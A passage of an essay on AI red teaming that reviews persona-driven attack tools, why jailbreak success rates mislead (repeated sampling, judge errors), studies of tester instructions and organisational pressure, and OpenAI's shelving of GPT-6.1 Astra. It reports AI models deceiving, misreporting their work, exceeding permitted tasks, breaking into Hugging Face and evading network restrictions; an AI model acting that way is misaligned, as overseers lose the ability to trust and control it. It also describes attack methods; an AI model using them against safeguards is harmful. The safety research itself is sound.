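| Ordinary users invented by software | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The expert personas raised the success rate, and the invented experts also increased variety. The two handwritten ordinary users did slightly worse than no persona. Deng and colleagues suggest that a clear motive makes an attack more effective, while details of everyday life mainly make the wording more varied. This is no more than a reasonable guess, because there were only two handwritten personas of each type.

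The results show that giving a tool a point of view can improve it, but they are little evidence of whether the tool can replace real people, because the baseline was another automated method rather than a human team. The variety score also counts different words rather than different faults, so a program that asked the health assistant about "tablets", "pills" and "medication" would score well even if all three questions revealed the same wrong dose.

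The starting requests also limited what the personas could find. Each came from a list of harms that other researchers had written, so the persona changed how the program asked for something harmful, but not which harm it looked for. A simulated Spanish-speaking mother might reword a request for dangerous information, but she wouldn't discover that the assistant had mistranslated *intoxicado* as "intoxicated", because the list contained only requests that a model ought to refuse.

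GPT-4o wrote the prompts, judged whether the replies were unsafe, and was one of the six models under attack. It may have judged its own replies differently from those of other models, which would distort the results for GPT-4o. All six targets are now fairly old, so the success rates don't describe current products.

#### Eleven practitioners and an interactive version

Deng and colleagues also built a version in which a person writes the personas and edits the prompts. They recruited 11 people who evaluate or red-team AI systems in industry. Each spent about 10 minutes attacking a model by hand, 10 minutes using a tool that offered a menu of harms and styles, and 30 minutes using the persona tool.

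Ten of the 11 testers wrote a persona based on themselves, often mentioning their hobbies. All of them were surprised by some of the prompts the tool produced from their own descriptions, and several said the suggestions helped when they had run out of ideas. So the tool may have led each tester to try more approaches, which is also the intended benefit of a more varied team.

The tool did less well at imitating members of a group. One participant noticed that most of the prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it. Deng and colleagues agree that the personas can be stereotypical, and recommend that people with relevant experience help write them when the stakes are high. This counts against replacing the sickle cell patients with simulated ones, although one participant's remark can't settle the matter. Participants thought the tool shouldn't replace human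 testers, but some saw it as a cheap alternative for teams that can't get any.

Participants who edited the software's prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect), while those who wrote more personas had fewer. This might mean that human skill in improving a prompt matters more than having many personas. But each edit also gave the tester another attempt, so those who edited more might have succeeded more only because they tried more often. The results are also inconsistent about the participant who wrote the most personas, who has no successes in one passage but a successful attack in another. With only 11 participants, a mistake about one of them could noticeably change the correlation.

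It is impossible to say how much the persona tool helped, because everyone used it last, after 20 minutes of practice, and for three times as long as either alternative. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the order problem and present the study as exploratory.

### Why success rates often can't be compared

The table shows why we can't tell whether people or tools do better by comparing the published success rates.

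| Test | Success rate | What the rate is a share of | Who judged success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crucible, by attempt | 2% | Single messages | The website |
| Crucible, by user | 49% | Users' efforts at each puzzle, with any number of messages | The website |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35% | Short conversations | The attackers |
| Korean graduates | 63% | Attempts they recorded | The attackers |
| RainbowPlus without personas | 15% | Prompts | GPT-4o |

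The two Crucible rates come from the same people, puzzles and messages, but one is about 25 times the other, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published claims about which attack works best, or which model is safest, compare things that aren't alike. They say two success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and if each rate measures its own quantity accurately. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If 65 per cent of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40 per cent on an old one survive for three, nobody can conclude that the new drug is better.

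#### The number of attempts

AI researchers sometimes make a similar mistake. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues reanalysed, the researchers reported success rates of 89 per cent for their own method and 31 per cent for a rival. But with their own method they had collected 392 replies to each harmful request and picked the one that a scoring program rated most harmful, while with the rival they had collected only one reply. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 per cent of the time, so the gap doesn't show which method is better.

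Chouldechova and colleagues then tried simple repetition themselves. They sent an older Llama model 160 supposedly harmful requests, without disguising them, and collected 50 replies to each at a setting that made the model's wording more random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 specially designed methods in an earlier study had reached 88 per cent on the same model, but with a different judge, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable.

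Much of a tool's high success rate may therefore come from repeated attempts. A vendor that sells a sophisticated attack should show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of attempts. Otherwise, a company choosing a tool might do nearly as well with a short program that its own engineer could write in an afternoon.

#### The goals

A success rate also depends on what the attackers were trying to achieve. Some of those 160 requests were hardly harmful, such as questions about how adult websites charge for subscriptions, which a model can answer without breaking any reasonable rule. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about politics against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, so a tool that got a model to answer all ten would have shown very little.

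Goals are especially likely to differ when a study compares people with tools. Testers who choose their own targets may pick easy ones, as crowds often do, or hard ones that interest them. Software usually works through a fixed list. If a pharmacist testing a hospital's assistant succeeds in 5 per cent of her attempts to get a fatal dose out of it, and a program succeeds in 60 per cent of its attempts to make the assistant swear, the hospital should be more worried by the pharmacist's result.

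#### The judges

Even when attempts and goals are the same, a judge can make equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce a harmful reply half the time, and a judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from both. Out of 100 replies from the first system, the judge might catch 38 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flag 8 harmless ones, which gives a success rate of 46 per cent. For the second system, it might catch 45 and wrongly flag 15, which gives 60 per cent. The second system would look much less safe only because the judge made different kinds of mistakes.

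The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. In one published test of two Claude models, a judge that followed simple rules rated an attack as successful 24 per cent of the time on the first model and 40 per cent on the second. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent.

The same could happen in a contest between people and tools. Some attacks confuse a model into writing nonsense, which automated judges sometimes score as a harmful answer. A tool that used such attacks would get credit for failures that a human expert would dismiss. But an automated judge without medical knowledge would miss the pharmacist's best findings. People who rate their own attacks, as the Korean graduates did, may also be generous, though for different reasons.

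#### The skill of the people

Comparing people with tools is harder than comparing two tools because the result depends on which people are tested. A tool that beats 100 visitors to a website might lose to five experienced attackers. The result also depends on who operates the tool. When an expert uses it to break into a product, her employer and the tool's vendor may credit the software, even though a beginner using the same program might have found nothing.

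### A fair test of the claim

None of these studies compared a better team using ordinary tools with an ordinary team using better ones. A company making that comparison would need several teams of each kind and judges who didn't know which team had found what. It should also assign the tools at random.

The company would also have to decide what to hold equal. Limiting every team to 500 messages would take away the better tools' main advantage. Giving every team the same number of hours would ignore the difference in price between a week of a pharmacist's time and a week's use of a program. A company with a fixed budget would probably do best to give each combination the same amount of money and count the distinct serious faults it finds. A success rate would be a poor measure, since a team could raise it by repeating an attack that already works.

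Even this would leave out the faults that every team missed. The company could plant 20 faults in a practice copy of the product and count how many each team found, but the test would favour the teams that think most like the person who invented the faults.

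## Whether instructions and authority matter more than staffing or tools

The hospital could hire the pharmacist, buy the better program and still give patients a fatal timetable. This could happen if someone told the team to look only for offensive language, or if the managers got the team's report two days before the launch and did nothing.

Testing prevents harm only if the team finds a fault and the company then fixes it. Suppose an ordinary team finds 40 per cent of the serious faults and the company fixes a quarter of those, removing 10 per cent of the total. With a better team that finds 80 per cent, the company would remove 20 per cent. If it kept the ordinary team but fixed three quarters of the findings, it would remove 30 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, but a company that ignores most of its testers' reports gains little by hiring better testers.

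### How instructions differ

In a November 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues examined the instructions organisers give testers. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation, and found that the instructions differed in 13 ways.

Two companies could test the same product for the same harm and give their testers almost entirely different instructions. Anthropic told its crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", while other organisers named a single field and listed the harms within it. Some instructions were one sentence long, others ran to more than 500 words, and some never explained what would count as harmful. Organisers usually give human testers an objective, some suggestions and a list of things they mustn't do. They give AI agents a role to play, and often tell them that no ethical limits apply.

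### An experiment with 22,500 simulated attacks

Feffer and colleagues then tested how much the differences matter. They took instructions from five real exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the testing company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and KAIST. The KAIST instructions came from the study of Korean graduates. A language model rewrote each set to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to people's autonomy, at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the next named loss of life, and the narrowest added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin.

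The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set. The first drafts didn't work, so the researchers used an automated method that revises an attack after each reply. They made 22,500 attempts against five models, and 20,812 gave usable results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the replies on a ten-point scale, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Version | Successful attacks |
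|---|---|---|
| How narrowly they named the harm | Broad | 18.3% |
| | Intermediate | 16.1% |
| | Narrow | 17.3% |
| Length | Short | 18.0% |
| | Medium | 14.9% |
| | Long | 19.2% |
| Worked examples | Included | 21.7% |
| | Left out | 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | Included | 15.1% |
| | Left out | 18.7% |

Examples made the largest difference in these averages, about seven percentage points. In the researchers' statistical model, instruction length was the strongest predictor of success, and short instructions did better than long ones after controlling for other differences. The effect of definitions was barely statistically significant.

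The averages for how narrowly the instructions named the harm hide large differences between the three kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Broad | Intermediate | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

The narrowest instructions worked best only for psychological harm. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five target models, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time with broad instructions and about 5 per cent with either narrower version. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm such as ricin poisoning makes the model refuse.

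Feffer and colleagues also compared the effects of the instructions and the model under attack. Changing the kind of harm testers were told to look for typically multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and changing the target model multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 20 and 21 per cent respectively. They conclude that what a company asks its testers to look for matters nearly as much as which model it gives them.

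This conclusion needs some care because asking for a different harm changes what is being tested as well as how the request is worded. Some harms may be easier to provoke, or easier for Gemini to recognise. The four features in the first table explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in results, and adding the kind of harm, the original instructions and the target model raised this to 10 per cent. However, the same patterns appeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with a more advanced commercial model, first as attacker and then as target, so they probably aren't specific to GLM-4.7-Flash.

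### What the simulation leaves open

The experiment can't show whether instructions matter more than team composition, because every attacker was a language model and the researchers never varied expertise. Feffer and colleagues say simulations can't replace research with human participants.

People might respond differently from models. The researchers suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a safety refusal in a model, but a definition is unlikely to make a paid tester refuse to work. A person told to look for ricin recipes also knows not to type "ricin" in her first message. Feffer and colleagues cite research showing that expertise affects how people interpret and question a task's framing. A pharmacist told to look for rude replies would probably still report one that gave a daily dose of methotrexate, while a crowdworker paid by the task has more reason to follow the instructions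 exactly.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on specificity, because the researchers didn't add or remove either one. They only compared original sets of instructions that had them with sets that didn't. The averages suggest that only two of the five sets included worked examples, and those two may have worked better for some other reason. Examples could also raise the success rate by giving attackers something to copy, in which case the company would collect more successful attacks but might not find more kinds of fault.

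If the pharmacist wrote the instructions and they turned out to have a large effect on people, part of that effect would come from having her on the team. An hour of her time before the test might even help the hospital more than a week of her time during it.

Instructions are also very easy to change. One extra sentence might have led Anthropic's crowdworkers to try the code-related attacks they missed. Feffer and colleagues want companies to publish their instructions, or at least describe them, since a test may find few harms of a given kind only because nobody asked the testers to look for them.

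### Seventeen practitioners in China

Instructions can also stop testers from looking. *Organization Matters* is based on interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming, manage it, or work closely with red teamers. Most of their teams had 4 to 50 members.

One interviewee worked on a social media platform's AI system that writes comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues each monitored a list of keywords, and they discussed only the words on those lists. Another interviewee wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, which government agencies and internet-monitoring firms had compiled. A linguist on either team would have had little use for her training. If the hospital gave its testers a list of banned words, the methotrexate timetable would pass because every word in it is harmless.

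Testing often came late. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that started after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Fixing a serious problem found that late can mean redesigning the product and missing the launch date, so managers have a reason not to want testers to find one.

In one case, a team testing weather prediction software got it to produce false disaster reports. The managers at first thought the more entertaining ones might help promote the product. The testers also got into the system through a back door and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The defenders, known as the blue team, couldn't repair the flaw because it lay in the system's basic design. The managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop their attacks. "They want the blue team to win," one tester said. On another project, a manager hinted on the fifth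 day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later.

The testers were often in a weak position to object. One government project assigned six junior red teamers to a system that 17 senior engineers were defending. Another team consisted of four part-time interns. Managers also gave some of the most unpleasant work to people with little power to refuse it. On one team, women ended up doing all the tests for pornography. According to an interviewee, managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit.

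These cases suggest that any description of a team's composition should include seniority. Companies often mention a tester's profession or the languages she speaks, but rarely say whether she is senior enough to argue with the head of a product. An experienced engineer might have had more success persuading the weather software's managers than an intern who had found the same flaw, although the managers might have overruled him too.

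Specialists had limited influence for other reasons. Psychologists helped one company develop a therapy chatbot but didn't know how generative AI works. Their standard questionnaires annoyed users when a chatbot sent them, so the company had to shorten the questionnaires. Another interviewee thought testers became less creative when they knew how their colleagues had trained a model, because they concentrated on weaknesses the training suggested.

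Better software might not have helped these teams much either. Eleven of 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but wouldn't rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One exception was an interviewee who used ChatGPT to turn a few good pieces of misinformation into many variants, a method his whole team adopted. The study appeared in November 2025, so these opinions concern older tools than the agents now on sale.

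### How far the interviews apply to American companies

Seventeen interviews can't show how common these problems are, even in China. The researchers found some participants through other participants, more than half had less than a year's experience, and their average age was 26. Several were university researchers who don't work on a company's products. The advertisements from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI mostly ask for more experience than these interviewees had.

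Regulation also differs. Chinese government agencies help compile lists of sensitive terms, and testers at American companies are unlikely to work from anything similar. But American companies can limit what testers do in other ways. The vendor staff who followed written instructions from Google's analysts may have had no more freedom than the man with the keyword list, depending on what the instructions said.

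Pressure before a launch is probably the most general of these problems, because it doesn't depend on Chinese law. *Organization Matters* cites earlier research in which AI ethics staff also struggled to get attention as a launch approached. One engineer in the study expected the biggest companies to behave better, since Microsoft and Baidu could emphasise security while their rivals were still trying to catch up. She said her own e-commerce company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. As far as the study shows, she has never seen Microsoft's red team at work, so her view of it is a guess.

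### Whether employees will recommend blocking a release

Some people doubt that a company's own staff will do much to stop a launch. An employee who recommends blocking a release is asking colleagues to give up months of work, and may own shares that would lose value. Everyone will remember the delay if she is wrong, and if she is right, nobody can prove it because the harm never happens. She may find it easier to call the problem serious, suggest a fix and leave the decision to someone else.

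Competition adds to the pressure. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) argues that companies have clear financial reasons to keep the best model on the market and that a rival may take advantage of any delay.

This argument is plausible, but the public record is a poor test of it. A company has little reason to announce that a tester asked for a delay and didn't get one, or that it postponed a product for a month, so a shortage of known cases doesn't show that employees keep quiet.

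Companies can also make it easier to stop a deployment. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went through a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use it internally. If the company sets the pass mark in advance, a tester only has to report that the model failed, without having to persuade anyone. Managers still choose the pass mark, though, and may be able to change it when a launch is at stake.

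### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do. A health assistant with these faults might message a pharmacy without asking the patient and then deny having sent the message.

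Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which press reports didn't identify. But it was less likely than that version to give up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI finds it hard to make a model persistent while keeping it within its limits.

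The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on its own staff's results, but much weaker evidence about red teams. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* credits the findings to OpenAI's safety team, and Digital Trends mentions only "researchers". Neither mentions a red team, outside testers of this model, or the occupations of the people involved. The faults may have come up in routine evaluations, with nobody playing an attacker. It is also unclear whether the testers recommended shelving the model or executives decided to shelve it after seeing the scores.

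OpenAI had unusual reasons to be careful that month. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it had just paused other work with its most capable models after another agent got around its network restrictions. GPT-6 Astra was also already on the market, so customers still had a product to use. But the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He expected some people to dismiss the decision as publicity, but pointed out that investors seemed to be reacting badly to safety concerns.

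Other recent halts had different causes. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in had done real damage, not after a tester's warning. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April because it was so good at finding software flaws, then released a derived version under tighter restrictions in June, according to Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema*.

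OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which says the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of GPT-6.1's problems, although it may be milder. OpenAI also found that the new model resisted jailbreaks less well, and it changed which high-risk requests the model refuses. So some test results led to a repair, but OpenAI released the model with at least one remaining weakness, which it disclosed.

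Some employees do seem willing to argue for holding models back. Exame relays an Axios report that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic may never reach the public. Axios based the report on interviews with more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions. Two days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. But a chief scientist can say this at much less risk than a contractor or a new recruit.

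OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after the GPT-6.2 release, describes two safety reviews that a model must pass, one before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Regular reviews give testers a chance to present bad results before a launch date is close. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from the systems that contain them during training. Using models as attackers avoids the career risk that human testers can face when they report problems, but people still have to act on the findings.
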